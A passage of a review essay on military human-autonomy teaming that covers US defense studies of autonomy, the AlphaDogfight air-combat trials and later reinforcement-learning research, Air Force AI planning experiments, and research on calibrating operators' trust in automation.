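# Trust, proficiency and common architectures in military human-autonomy teaming

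## What have military studies asked of autonomous systems?

In human-autonomy teaming, people and autonomous systems work on a shared task and depend on each other to complete it. American military interest in it grew with the use of drones and ground robots in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. People steered nearly all of these machines remotely. Since 2012, several official studies have tried to list the qualities a more independent machine would need before people could fight alongside it. The fullest list is in *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019). Greg Zacharias was Chief Scientist of the US Air Force from 2015 to 2018, and most of his co-authors worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory. They want autonomous systems to be proficient, trusted and flexible, and to be built on common architectures, meaning a shared division into functions and interfaces.

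### Automation and autonomy

Automation carries out a task by steps that its designers fixed in advance. The standard example is an airliner's autoland system, which can land the aircraft with nobody touching the controls but does nothing else, and does it the same way every time. As such systems grew more capable, people began to call them autonomous, which Zacharias and colleagues regard as a mistake.

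One study offers a "placeholder" instead of its own formal definition of an autonomous system, modelled on how a supervisor deals with a competent subordinate. People tell the system what to do, including the goal and its place in the larger mission, and what not to do, through operating constraints or rules of engagement. They may also tell it why, so that it can follow the commander's intent. They do not tell it how to do the task, or how to respond when a component fails or the enemy does something nobody planned for. Ideally, the system also reports whatever its human teammates need to know.

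This describes how people give orders to a machine more than it describes the machine, so many cases remain hard to classify. In an appendix, the Air Force Research Laboratory tries to settle some of them by checking eleven familiar systems for flexibility in their task, their role towards people, and their method. A garage door opener, an air-to-air missile and a robot vacuum cleaner have none. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not responded to warnings, then hands control back. The laboratory counts this as a change in its role towards the pilot, but concedes that some people would still call the system merely automated.

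None of the eleven systems shows more than one kind of flexibility, and none shows flexibility of task. The classification is not entirely consistent, since the main text cites AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a well-known example of flexible method, but the appendix credits it with no flexibility. Even so, by the paper's own standard, full autonomy was a goal that no existing system had reached in 2019.

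Earlier studies defined autonomy differently. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) defines it as any capability that makes an action automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing", which would include the autoland system. The board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, also insisted that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) uses a stricter definition, under which a system that follows rules with no room for deviation is only automated. An autonomous system must put together and choose between courses of action, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The 2019 working definition is much closer to the 2016 one.

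### From levels of autonomy to teams

Before 2012, engineers usually described an autonomous system by placing it on a scale. The scale ran from manual control to a machine that decided everything, possibly ignoring the human.

The Defense Science Board reviewed many of the Pentagon's own studies of such "levels of autonomy" and concluded that they did more harm than good. Its main argument is that a real system does several things at once, often at different levels. A drone might hold its course unaided while a person decides where to point the camera. The sensible division of work between operator and machine also changes between take-off, transit and a sudden change of target. And because developers treated higher levels as the goal, they improved the machine and neglected how it worked with its operator. As a result, individual functions worked, but the machine and operator together coped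 badly with surprises.

The board wanted designers to decide, for each function, what the computer does and what the person does, and to examine the result from three angles. The first is rank, since the person steering a vehicle, the section leader and the mission commander each need different help. The second is the phase of the mission. The third is the trade-offs that designers often make without noticing. For instance, a system tuned to situations its designers understood will give more precise results in those situations but break more easily in others.

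This advice drew on problems in the field. The services had rushed unmanned systems into combat, crews often first learned to use them in combat, and commanders had to find extra staff to work around the systems' limitations. The board attributed much of the slow uptake of autonomy to commanders and operators who did not trust a system to work as intended in every situation. Its research priorities seem to have had some effect. *Autonomous Horizons*, a 2016 briefing by Zacharias that previewed the later volume, credited them with driving the four technology areas of the Pentagon's autonomy research community: machine perception and reasoning, collaboration between people and machines, teams of many machines, and testing.

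Mica Endsley, Zacharias's predecessor as Chief Scientist, made the team the centre of the argument. In the first volume of the series, the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), she reasoned that autonomy was unlikely to work perfectly for every function in the foreseeable future. Airmen would therefore have to go on working with it, and some forty years of research on automation showed how badly that can go. She listed five difficulties:

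- Software is rarely robust enough to run without human oversight.
- Operators lose track of the situation when a machine does the work, and then perform poorly when they have to step in.
- Handling a complex machine adds mental work of its own.
- Decision aids often make people slower without making them more accurate.
- People trust a system more or less than its reliability in the circumstances deserves.

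Only the software problem would exist if the machine worked alone. The other four arise when a person works with it, so Endsley thought better algorithms would not be enough.

Endsley's remedy was "flexible autonomy", in which control of a task, a subsystem or a whole vehicle passes back and forth between airman and machine as circumstances change. The airman normally decides when to hand over. The machine might take control by itself in a few cases, such as when time is very short or a loss of life is imminent, but a person still decides whether to use weapons. The board had advised giving up levels of autonomy, but Endsley kept a range from fully manual to fully autonomous. She applied it to individual functions and let the setting change during a mission, so her position is closer to the board's than the difference in terms suggests.

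The Defense Science Board's 2016 study shifted the emphasis again, to trust. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain, and trustworthiness is the qualities of the system that would justify that willingness. The board asked designers to make a system trustworthy and to let people tell, once it is in use, whether it is still working within its competence. The board thought this was harder for the military than for business, because a military system may have to work in unfamiliar surroundings against an opponent who is trying to deceive it, while a warehouse robot works in a benign place that its owner can rearrange to suit it.

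The board then named six barriers to trust:

- The machine senses and reasons unlike a person.
- It does not know enough about its own condition or its surroundings.
- People cannot easily observe, predict, redirect or audit it.
- People and machine do not understand each other's goals.
- The interfaces between them are poor.
- The machine learns, and so outgrows the tests it passed.

Five of these barriers reappear in the 2019 volume, lightly reworded. The volume moves learning to the qualities that make a system proficient and lists a lack of joint training as a barrier in its place. Learning makes a system better at its job but also makes old evidence about it less useful, and neither study resolves this tension.

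Overall, the 2016 study urged the Pentagon to move faster. The Federation of American Scientists commentary *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* noted that the board had not considered catastrophic failures in any depth, which seems a fair complaint about a study that urged speed.

### The 2019 scheme

Zacharias and colleagues took the earlier lists and arranged them into eleven items in three groups.

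| Group | Item | What the authors want |
|---|---|---|
| Properties for proficiency | Situated agency | The system senses its surroundings, reasons about them and acts on them, in a continuing loop |
| | Adaptive cognition | It switches between ways of reasoning, from simple rules to planning |
| | Multiagent emergence | It works with other systems so that the group can behave in ways nobody designed into one member |
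| | Experiential learning | It measures its own performance and improves with experience |
| Tenets of trust | Cognitive congruence and transparency | It tackles a problem much as a skilled person would, and people can follow its reasons |
| | Situation awareness | It keeps track of its own health and its surroundings, and anticipates changes in how well it will perform |
| | Human-systems integration | It communicates through interfaces that come naturally to people |
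| | Human-system teaming and training | People and system train together until each has a working model of the other |
| Principles of flexibility | Task flexibility | It changes its task or goal as the mission requires |
| | Peer flexibility | It moves between the roles of subordinate, equal and supervisor |
| | Cognitive flexibility | It changes how it carries out a task, both on the spot and over time |

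On this view, flexibility is the true mark of autonomous behaviour, and the other two groups exist to produce it. Among the proficiency attributes, situated agency and experiential learning support all three kinds of flexibility, because a system that cannot read its situation or learn from it has no basis for changing anything. Multiagent emergence also contributes to peer flexibility, and adaptive cognition to cognitive flexibility.

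The four tenets add up to a single overall level of trust. Proficiency makes flexible behaviour possible, but the people and machines around a system must also be willing to permit it, and they allow it a wider range of tasks, roles and methods as their trust rises. The paper predicts that a system that falls short on proficiency, trust or flexibility will fail in the field. Users will replace a system that lacks proficiency and leave one they do not trust switched off, and one that lacks flexibility will stop being useful when circumstances change.

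Adaptive cognition and cognitive flexibility are nearly the same idea, which makes it less impressive that one leads to the other. The paper also blurs trust and trustworthiness somewhat. It summarises its design goals as proficiency, trustworthiness and flexibility, but its recommendation is for designers "to ensure trust". Engineers can make an aircraft trustworthy, but whether a particular pilot trusts it depends partly on the pilot, and the paper says elsewhere that the right level of trust is sometimes low.

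An invented example at the end of the volume illustrates three kinds of flexibility. A team of autonomous drones patrols a no-fly zone along a border and reports troop movements to an operations centre. The drones take direction from the centre, but they also query one another and nearby crewed aircraft as equals to check a suspicious sighting, which is peer flexibility. When an attack begins, some of them switch from surveillance to defence while the rest keep watching, which is task flexibility. They use jamming, call for a cyberattack on a radar station and request naval missiles, and when one countermeasure fails they try another combination, which is cognitive flexibility. Afterwards they look for survivors and work out what relief supplies the area needs.

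People in this story serve mainly as approvers. Releasing munitions, for example, would "likely require" human approval. The tenets of trust hardly appear, because nobody in the operations centre doubts a recommendation, misreads a display or has to decide whether a task is beyond the drones' abilities. The story works as an illustration of flexibility, but it doesn't explain how the people at the centre came to rely on the drones.

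### What the recommendations rest on

All of these studies are advisory. No programme has to follow the 2019 volume, which carries a disclaimer that its opinions and recommendations are solely the author's and do not necessarily represent the views of the Air Force or the Department of Defense.

The method Zacharias and colleagues used affects how much weight their recommendations deserve. They began with the properties they thought a good system would need, added background from several research fields, and derived recommendations from these. They say openly that this differs from the usual approach in such studies, which is to make observations, draw findings from them and then recommend something in response. They "believe" that the properties and tenets are necessary and allow that the lists may be incomplete. They report no trial in which a system with these properties did better than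 one without them.

They checked their categories against a rather mixed set of seven earlier studies: both Defense Science Board reports, a 2004 journal article by Gary Klein and others on making automation a "team player", an earlier Air Force technology forecast, a study of AI research for the Pentagon, a 2002 conference paper and an online magazine article about autonomous weapons. Klein's article has the most demanding idea of teaming of the seven. In it, team members, whether human or machine, agree to cooperate, and each must stay predictable to the others and open to their direction.

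The seven studies offer a good deal of advice on how systems should behave and work with people, but only one makes recommendations about architectures. The case for common architectures therefore has little earlier consensus behind it. Several of the studies call for better ways to test autonomous systems, but the 2019 volume says it is too early to recommend anything on test and evaluation beyond more research. Endsley had reserved verification for a third volume, and that was still the plan in Zacharias's briefing.

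James Landreth, a US Navy officer who reviewed the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, found it a valuable reference but objected that it proposes to redesign how the military fights without tying the redesign to combat efficiency. He wanted it to show that autonomous systems would do required military tasks faster, better, more cheaply or more safely, and suggested measures such as reconnaissance flight hours per pilot. He was also wary of the promise of smaller crews, given the mixed record of earlier high-technology programmes. His main objection seems right, since a list of desirable properties does not show which of them are worth paying for.

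The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine returned to the subject in 2022 with *Human-AI Teaming: State-of-the-Art and Research Needs*, which the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored. The committee, chaired by Endsley, reviewed the research on how people and AI systems work together and set out what remained to be studied, including trust, transparency, shared awareness and training. It accepted the description of AI as part of a team but held that a person should be in charge, for both practical and ethical reasons. That position is in tension with the 2019 idea of peer flexibility, under which a machine may sometimes supervise.

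The US Air Force is now testing many of these ideas in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first prototypes.

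## What makes an autonomous system proficient?

A proficient system does its tasks well in the environment and with the teammates its designers intended. Zacharias and colleagues attribute proficiency to situated agency, adaptive cognition, multiagent emergence and experiential learning. Engineers had already built all of these in some form by 2019. Adaptive cognition was the boldest of the four, because it assumed that a capable machine would have several quite different ways of reasoning and choose the right one for each situation. Some, but not all, of the most capable systems built since then work this way.

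### Situated agency

In situated agency, a system senses, reasons and acts in a loop, which closes when it senses the effects of its own actions. This feedback lets the system correct itself. A machine that plans a route from a stored map and then follows it without sensing its surroundings cannot detect that a bridge has fallen. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, set out the idea of such a loop in 1948. He proposed connecting a fast computer to artificial sense organs, such as photoelectric cells, and to motors, with strain gauges to feed back what the motors had done.

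A thermostat is an agent under this definition. Zacharias and colleagues do not count it as autonomous because a person sets its goal, whereas an autonomous agent in some sense "owns" its goals. This seems to conflict with their working definition, in which people tell an autonomous system what to do. The two ideas are probably compatible if people set the overall goal and the system sets its own subgoals, as in their main example.

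The number of people in the loop varies. The Air Force needed about 170 people to keep a single Predator or Reaper drone operating over long periods. At the other extreme, one person might steer the centre of a swarm and leave the aircraft to keep clear of each other. With many people and many machines, it may become difficult to tell who is controlling whom. The paper also describes an agent that monitors its human partner. It senses signs of strain, assesses whether the person can still do the task, and helps by changing the display, offering advice or even supplying "biochemical enhancers".

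### Emergence and learning

The usual example of multiagent emergence is the wedge formation of flying birds, which no single bird plans. Each bird saves energy by flying in the updraft beside the bird ahead and prefers a clear view of the horizon. Those two preferences are enough to produce the wedge. Researchers have produced flocks and formations of robots from four similar rules: head for a place, keep some distance from the others, stay with the group, and avoid obstacles. The group keeps going when some robots fail because no single robot is essential.

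Emergence can also happen inside one machine. The Roomba vacuum cleaner's path across the floor emerges from more than sixty simple behaviours arranged in layers, some of which can override others. The same volume's appendix lists a robot vacuum cleaner as having no flexibility of any kind, so emergence alone evidently does not make a machine flexible.

It is hard to design rules for individual members that will achieve a goal set for the whole group. Zacharias and colleagues call the choice of rules an open research question, and designers mostly settle it by trial and error in simulation. Under one formal test, a group's behaviour counts as emergent only if it surprises an observer who knows the design, but such surprises are undesirable in a weapon. Zacharias and colleagues warn that systems from different services will operate together, with no single designer in charge, while an enemy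 tries to disrupt them. They call for research on how to bound the possible outcomes.

To learn from experience, a system needs a score for its own performance and a way to change its structure or settings to raise that score. Its knowledge can come from what designers build in beforehand, what it learns in use, and what it receives from other machines or people. The choice of score matters because a network that learns to minimise its errors on a set of photographs may learn something other than what people mean by the categories. A little added noise can then make it misread a picture that people would still recognise. When machines learn in a team, each one's surroundings keep changing because its teammates are learning too, whereas standard methods rely on the surroundings staying the same. A machine that keeps learning is also harder to test.

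### Two robots and a closed door

Zacharias and colleagues introduce adaptive cognition with a half-minute video that the robotics company Boston Dynamics published in February 2018. A dog-like robot walks up to a closed door, stops and turns away. A second robot of the same model, fitted with an arm, comes in, turns the handle and holds the door open while the first walks out. People were almost certainly directing both robots from off screen, so Zacharias and colleagues use the video as a thought experiment about what the robots would have needed in order to do this without human direction.

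They begin with a production system, a program made of IF-THEN rules that each turn the present situation into one nearer the goal. Allen Newell and colleagues described an early version, the General Problem Solver, in 1959, and John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom later extended it into a program called Soar. In such a system the episode would run as follows:

1. The armless robot has the goal of leaving through the doorway. Its rule is that if it is in the room and the door is open, it walks out. The door is closed, so the rule does not apply and the program has reached an impasse.
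2. The program responds by creating a subgoal, which is to open the door.
3. None of the robot's rules opens a door without an arm. This new impasse leads to another subgoal, which is to enlist the robot that has one.
4. The request sets off the helper's own rules, and it opens the door.

This apparent resourcefulness depends on somebody having written the right rules. Suppose the helper's battery dies as it reaches for the handle. The closed door and the disabled helper now block the armless robot, and every subgoal it can produce is still aimed at getting through that doorway. Even if another door is open across the room and the robot could easily walk to it, the robot will not look for it, because nothing in its rules makes the other door relevant.

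To get out, the robot has to replace its goal with the more general one of leaving the room by any route. The paper calls this a supergoal. Reframing the problem this way requires no new method of reasoning, since the same IF-THEN machinery can work on the new goal. The paper adds that people find reframing hard too. A teammate's dead battery is the sort of situation that designers do not foresee. Critics of early expert systems, which were programs built from specialists' rules, complained in the 1980s that designers had to keep adding rules for such situations.

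Zacharias and colleagues do not explain where the supergoal comes from. A robot told only to go through a particular door cannot judge whether a different door would do unless it also has the reason for going through. The researchers' working definition allows people to tell a system the reason for a task as well as the task itself, so people can supply the supergoal. It also allows them to tell the system what not to do, which matters just as much here, because a robot free to take any route could go through a window.

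### Choosing among many methods

The *Society of Mind* theory of Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, offers a model for a machine with more than one method of reasoning. In this theory, a mind consists of many simple agents, each with its own small job, and several agents can do any given mental task in different ways. Minsky defended this idea with an imaginary argument among experts. A mathematician recommends logic, but a specialist in neural networks objects that logic is too rigid for common sense. A linguist finds neural networks even more rigid and prefers everyday language, while others favor networks of concepts or probabilities. Minsky would keep all of these methods, because each expert has a fair point about the weaknesses of the others.

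Having many methods creates a new problem, because the system must then decide which to use. Minsky suggested managers that would suppress approaches that had failed in similar situations, others that would break the system out of loops, and others that would recall roughly similar past cases. Laird and Rosenbloom had turned Newell's ideas into a working program, but little work followed to do the same for Minsky's theory, so it remains unclear how the managers would do their job.

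Watson, which IBM built to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, used more than 100 techniques to analyse questions, find sources, propose answers and weigh the evidence for each. IBM's engineers used machine learning, rather than hand-written rules, to choose between the results. They trained a selector on questions with known answers, and it also estimated how confident the system should be, which helped Watson decide whether to answer.

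Watson had two advantages that a combat system would lack. Its engineers had a supply of old questions with agreed answers, all in roughly the same form, and no comparable collection of battles exists. Watson could also run many techniques on the same clue and compare their answers before giving one. A pilot cannot fly three manoeuvres and then keep the best one. Similarly, a machine that has to act must often choose its method before it sees the result, or test the methods in a simulation that may be wrong.

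The computer scientist Pedro Domingos describes five schools of machine learning, each with its own ways of representing and acquiring knowledge. A machine that reasons in five ways may therefore also have to learn in five ways, which would make it harder to build. Domingos hopes for a single "master algorithm" that could serve all five schools, but Zacharias and colleagues treat this as a conjecture.

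### Thinking about thinking

Either a person or the system itself has to notice when the current method isn't working. The psychologist John Flavell coined the term "metacognition" for thinking about one's own thinking. In a machine, it means that the system checks its own reasoning. The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed three layers: the lowest reacts to the world, the middle one deliberates, and the top one monitors the middle one and learns from its mistakes. In the door example, the top layer would detect that the robot had been generating subgoals for some time without getting closer to leaving. Zacharias and colleagues believe that adaptive cognition will require some form of metacognition, perhaps in layers like these.

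They also quote a 2005 review by Michael Cox, which calls metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, "intractable" in the general case. A problem is intractable if the work of solving it exactly grows so fast with its size that no computer could finish in a useful time. Metareasoning is this hard because, to choose the best thing to think about next, a system would have to estimate how each possible line of thought might change its eventual decision. That estimate takes time too, and the system would need to decide how much time to spend on it.

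Cox still thought metacognition could make a system robust, because many intractable problems have approximate solutions that work well enough. One is the "anytime" method, which has an answer ready whenever it is interrupted and improves the answer if left to run. Another is to learn from practice which method tends to suit which situation, as IBM did. Both avoid the general problem by relying on rules of thumb about when to think harder or differently, and those rules are only as good as the experience behind them. That experience is thinnest in unforeseen situations, where the case for adaptive cognition was supposed to be strongest.

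### AlphaDogfight

A year after the volume appeared, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a public contest to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns, and their methods ranged from hand-written expert systems to pure machine learning. In the final, in August 2020, the company Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its program then won all five engagements against a pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

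Both finalists used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, but they organised it differently. Lockheed's program came close to the 2019 prescription. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes three neural networks, each able to fight a whole engagement in its own style. One tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. The other two would shoot from any angle, including head on, and differed in how much risk they took at close range. The engineers then froze these three and trained a fourth network, the selector, which assessed the fight ten times a second and chose which of them should fly.

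Against every opponent the engineers tried, the selector won at least as often as the best of the three styles on its own, and against many it did much better. It also used the styles in different proportions against different opponents. So a machine can learn to choose between methods, and doing so can improve its performance. But this selector had only three options, a clear score and an enormous amount of practice. Its options were also networks of the same type with different rewards, whereas Minsky had in mind a choice between logic, probability and analogy.

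Heron did not use the hierarchy. In *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, Host reports that Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president of research, credited the win to learning everything together, from aircraft control to tactical decisions. According to Tech Monitor, Heron's lead machine-learning engineer said after the match that the team had not tried to add any expert systems, and that the final program had trained against 102 other agents with different habits and designs.

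The score of 16 to 4 doesn't show which of the two designs is better, because the teams differed in too many other ways. Heron's engineer also pointed to smooth control and to how often the program could adjust its aim, and DeMay and colleagues attribute the win to accurate head-on gun attacks. The result does show that a program can fight well in a narrow task without several explicit methods.

The contest was narrow. The programs received perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor provides. According to *AI Versus Ace*, a news item about the contest, Heron's program had trained for the equivalent of about twelve years of combat, but the rules did not allow programs to keep learning during the competition. The most adaptive contestant in the last match may have been Banger. He lost the early fights at the first pass, then changed in the fifth to hard manoeuvres out of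 the plane of the fight and lasted much longer before losing.

### Air combat since 2025

Later researchers have moved from duels to formations, where choosing and cooperating matter more. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate networks to get behind an enemy, to attack and to escape. A "commander" network then learned in three-against-three fights which skill each aircraft should use. Its side won 90% of simulated fights at three against three and 83% at ten against ten, a size it had not been trained on.

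The opponents in these tests had the same training in the same three skills, but chose among them at random, with fixed probabilities of 70% for attack, 20% for positioning and 10% for escape. The commander's average mix in ten-against-ten tests was almost identical, at 72%, 21% and 7%. Its advantage must therefore have come mainly from using each skill at the right moment. This result is unusually good evidence that choosing a method well is valuable in itself.

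The comparison with a single network is much weaker. Selmonaj and colleagues also trained one network to do everything, and it won none of its fights at any size. But it faced strong opponents from the start, without the gradually harder training and varied opponents used to train the three skills. Heron's single network trained against a large league of opponents and beat everybody, so the missing preparation may explain much of the failure.

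Lockheed and Selmonaj's group both chose their lists of skills by hand, based on what pilots know about dogfighting. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), which proposes changing roles within a formation, criticises existing hierarchies for dividing up situations by rules of thumb or fixing each aircraft's task in advance. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed skills may limit adaptation to new situations. A commander can only choose from its list, so when nothing on it fits, the commander is in much the same position as the robot facing the closed door.

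A hybrid from Brazil keeps even more of the old methods. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, started with a behaviour tree, a hand-written hierarchy that determines what an aircraft does in each situation. A learned network replaced only the part that handles engagements with enemy fighters. Collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base stayed hand-written and could take over from the network at any time. The authors value this arrangement because people can still inspect most of the system.

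In the two-against-two fights at long range, the program rewarded the pair rather than each aircraft. For every pairing of a friendly and an enemy aircraft, it compared how directly each was pointing at the other. A friendly aircraft aimed straight at an enemy that was flying directly away scored 1, the reverse scored −1, and a head-on meeting scored 0. The program averaged the four scores and added a bonus for useful speed. In informal trials with individual rewards, the aircraft had pursued conflicting aims and left the formation uncovered. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings of fights with the shared reward recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training, though nobody had programmed either.

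This useful form of multiagent emergence suggests that specifying what the group should achieve, and using training to find the rules, can partly solve the problem of choosing rules for individuals. However, the pilots judged only by eye, and the fights took place at constant altitude against opponents that never adapted. Dantas and colleagues warn that the network may have learned to exploit a predictable enemy.

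### One large model or many methods?

Zacharias and colleagues predicted that ever deeper neural networks built from the same types of layer would not lead to a cognitively flexible system. Large language models have since made this look wrong. One network can apply explicit rules, divide a task into subgoals, write a program to do a calculation, and restate the goal when it gets stuck. Nobody had to build in a separate method for each of these, or a manager to choose between them. A current model given the dead battery problem in words will readily suggest looking for another door.

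Yet military researchers who use such models rarely use them alone. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025) describes a model that takes in images as well as text and commands a group of ground robots. It observes the whole battlefield, while a conventional expert system guides its planning. Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, uses a language model for the more modest job of answering pilots' questions, based on passages that a search program retrieves from tactical manuals. The system runs without a network connection. Three Brazilian fighter pilots rated its answers to five questions, and the average ratings ranged from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the model. The main weakness was the relevance of the retrieved passages. The trial was very small and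 tested an adviser, so it provides little evidence about whether a language model can plan a mission.

Systems still combine many methods, but engineers mostly decide in advance which method handles which task. They use a learned model for tasks that are hard to write explicit rules for, and conventional software where they want to know exactly what will happen. This differs from the 2019 picture of a machine that chooses its own way of thinking. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a 2025 paper on AI agents in general, is closer to that picture in one respect, because it treats better cognition and awareness of one's own reasoning as matters for the whole system, not just the model at its centre.

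### Outside the training conditions

A learned system can fail because of differences that no person would notice. When Lockheed's engineers moved their program to a different type of graphics processor, the same networks given the same inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The program acted fifty times a second, so the differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. Because the engineers were working in a simulator, they only had to run the same fight twice to find the difference. They then fixed the problem by rounding off the numbers during training.

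The success of Selmonaj's commander in larger battles is limited evidence of adaptability. For each aircraft, the commander considers only the two nearest enemies and the nearest friend, so its input in a fight of ten against ten is much like its input in a fight of three against three. A new weapon would be a much bigger change. The simulation had no missiles, and the paper leaves open whether the design would work with them.

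Missing information is a more ordinary problem. Dantas and colleagues trained networks to imitate a pilot's control movements from 30 recorded simulator flights of a pop-up attack, in which an aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives on a target. With sixteen measurements of the aircraft's state, their best network accounted for 97% of the variation in the pilot's inputs. With only the seven that instruments report directly, it accounted for 67%, and the figure for a simpler network with no memory of preceding moments fell from 73% to 32%. Adding artificial flights to the training data made every network worse when the networks had all sixteen measurements.

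All of these results come from simulators. Learned controllers have since flown on the X-62A, a modified F-16, but the published research on formations and tactics still relies largely on simulation.

The US Air Force has tested AI planning software with working staff in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, in 2025, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's, according to the Department of War. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Such flaws are not surprising, because the developers had only two weeks, but they show how much performance can depend on one design choice.

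The third experiment went better. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software produced courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of those from the best system were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. Comparing the best system with typical human performance overstates the gap between an average tool and a good planner, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In an official Air Force article quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), the officer in charge said the team had seen no hallucinations, meaning made-up information presented as fact. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the series continued in 2026.

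The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted the Air Force's enthusiastic press release about the 2025 tests with an official's more cautious remarks. He said a person would still have to check the plans and make the decision. According to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, he said the software might, for example, fail to choose the right sensor for the weather, but had not proposed anything absurd, such as sending tanks on an air mission.

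Metacognition was meant to catch that kind of mistake. None of the air-combat programs described here has a component that judges whether the program's reasoning still suits the situation. The Brazilian behaviour tree comes closest, since its hand-written parts can take control from the learned one, but they respond to hazards such as a possible collision, not to poor tactics. The planning experiments relied on a person to check the machine's reasoning. At 6,000 solutions an hour, that person would have had about half a second for each.

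## How much should an operator trust an autonomous system?

An operator with half a second to check each plan cannot check it properly, but must still decide how much to rely on the software. Operators of simpler machines have faced this decision for decades. The standard account of how they get it wrong is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which draws together research on trust between people, within organisations, and between people and machines. Lee and See argue that people should trust a machine as much as its capabilities deserve, which is hard because those capabilities change from one situation to the next.

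### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that a person holds towards a machine when they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as switching on an autopilot or following its advice. Some earlier writers had defined trust as an intention or an action, which hides the other causes of reliance. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and circumstances affect whether the person carries out that intention. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to set it up.

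People who trust their own skill more than the machine tend to take manual control, but they sometimes misjudge their own skill or the machine's. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, so designers can work on it directly. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 128 earlier works, divides trustworthiness into two parts. The system must be dependably able to do its job, and people must have the means to assess whether it will. Without those means, people may not use a system even if it deserves their trust.

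### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Much of this research borrows three criteria from studies of trust at work. People trust a colleague who has the skills for the job (ability), keeps to principles they accept (integrity) and means them well (benevolence). Zacharias and colleagues apply these criteria to autonomous systems. They define integrity as having no hidden values, and warn that an enemy could compromise a system's integrity by tampering with the data it learns from. They define benevolence as the belief that the system intends no harm to its human teammate.

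Máté and colleagues object that a machine cannot intend good or be honest in the way a person can. This seems right, and Lee and See's version of the triad largely avoids the problem by replacing ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

A machine's record of good performance helps an operator predict how it will perform in similar conditions. An operator who also knows how the machine works can reasonably guess how it will perform in new conditions, and one who knows its purpose can tell when they are using it for a job its designers didn't have in mind. Lee and See report that trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be fragile.

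### Overtrust and undertrust

Zacharias and colleagues illustrate the two ways of getting trust wrong with a simple square:

| | Unreliable system | Reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Overtrust | Appropriate trust |
| **Low trust** | Appropriate distrust | Undertrust |

Overtrust leads people to rely on a machine when they should not. In one example from the 2019 volume, a DC-10 airliner landed at Kennedy Airport about 50 knots too fast and halfway down the runway. A faulty automatic throttle was probably responsible, and the crew apparently weren't watching their speed. Undertrust leads people to do without a machine that would have helped. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

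Military researchers still worry about both "automation bias", which is over-reliance on a machine's recommendations, and "algorithm aversion", which is premature distrust of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on both. The paper also notes that the United States used AI-enabled decision-support systems in its war against Iran.

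The square has a serious weakness, because it gives each system a single level of reliability. The DC-10's throttle presumably worked on most flights, so the crew's high trust would have counted as appropriate on the square until the landing when the throttle failed.

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a machine's capability. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and it is poor if a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment. For example, an operator might trust a drone's navigation but not its target recognition, and trust the navigation less when an enemy is jamming its signals.

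### Telling good advice from bad

A made-up example shows why average trust is a poor guide. A system gives an operator 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one counts as a correct decision.

| Operator's behaviour | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 0 | 900 |
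| Accepts 90% of both kinds | 810 | 10 | 820 |
| Accepts 95% of the right ones and rejects 60% of the wrong ones | 855 | 60 | 915 |

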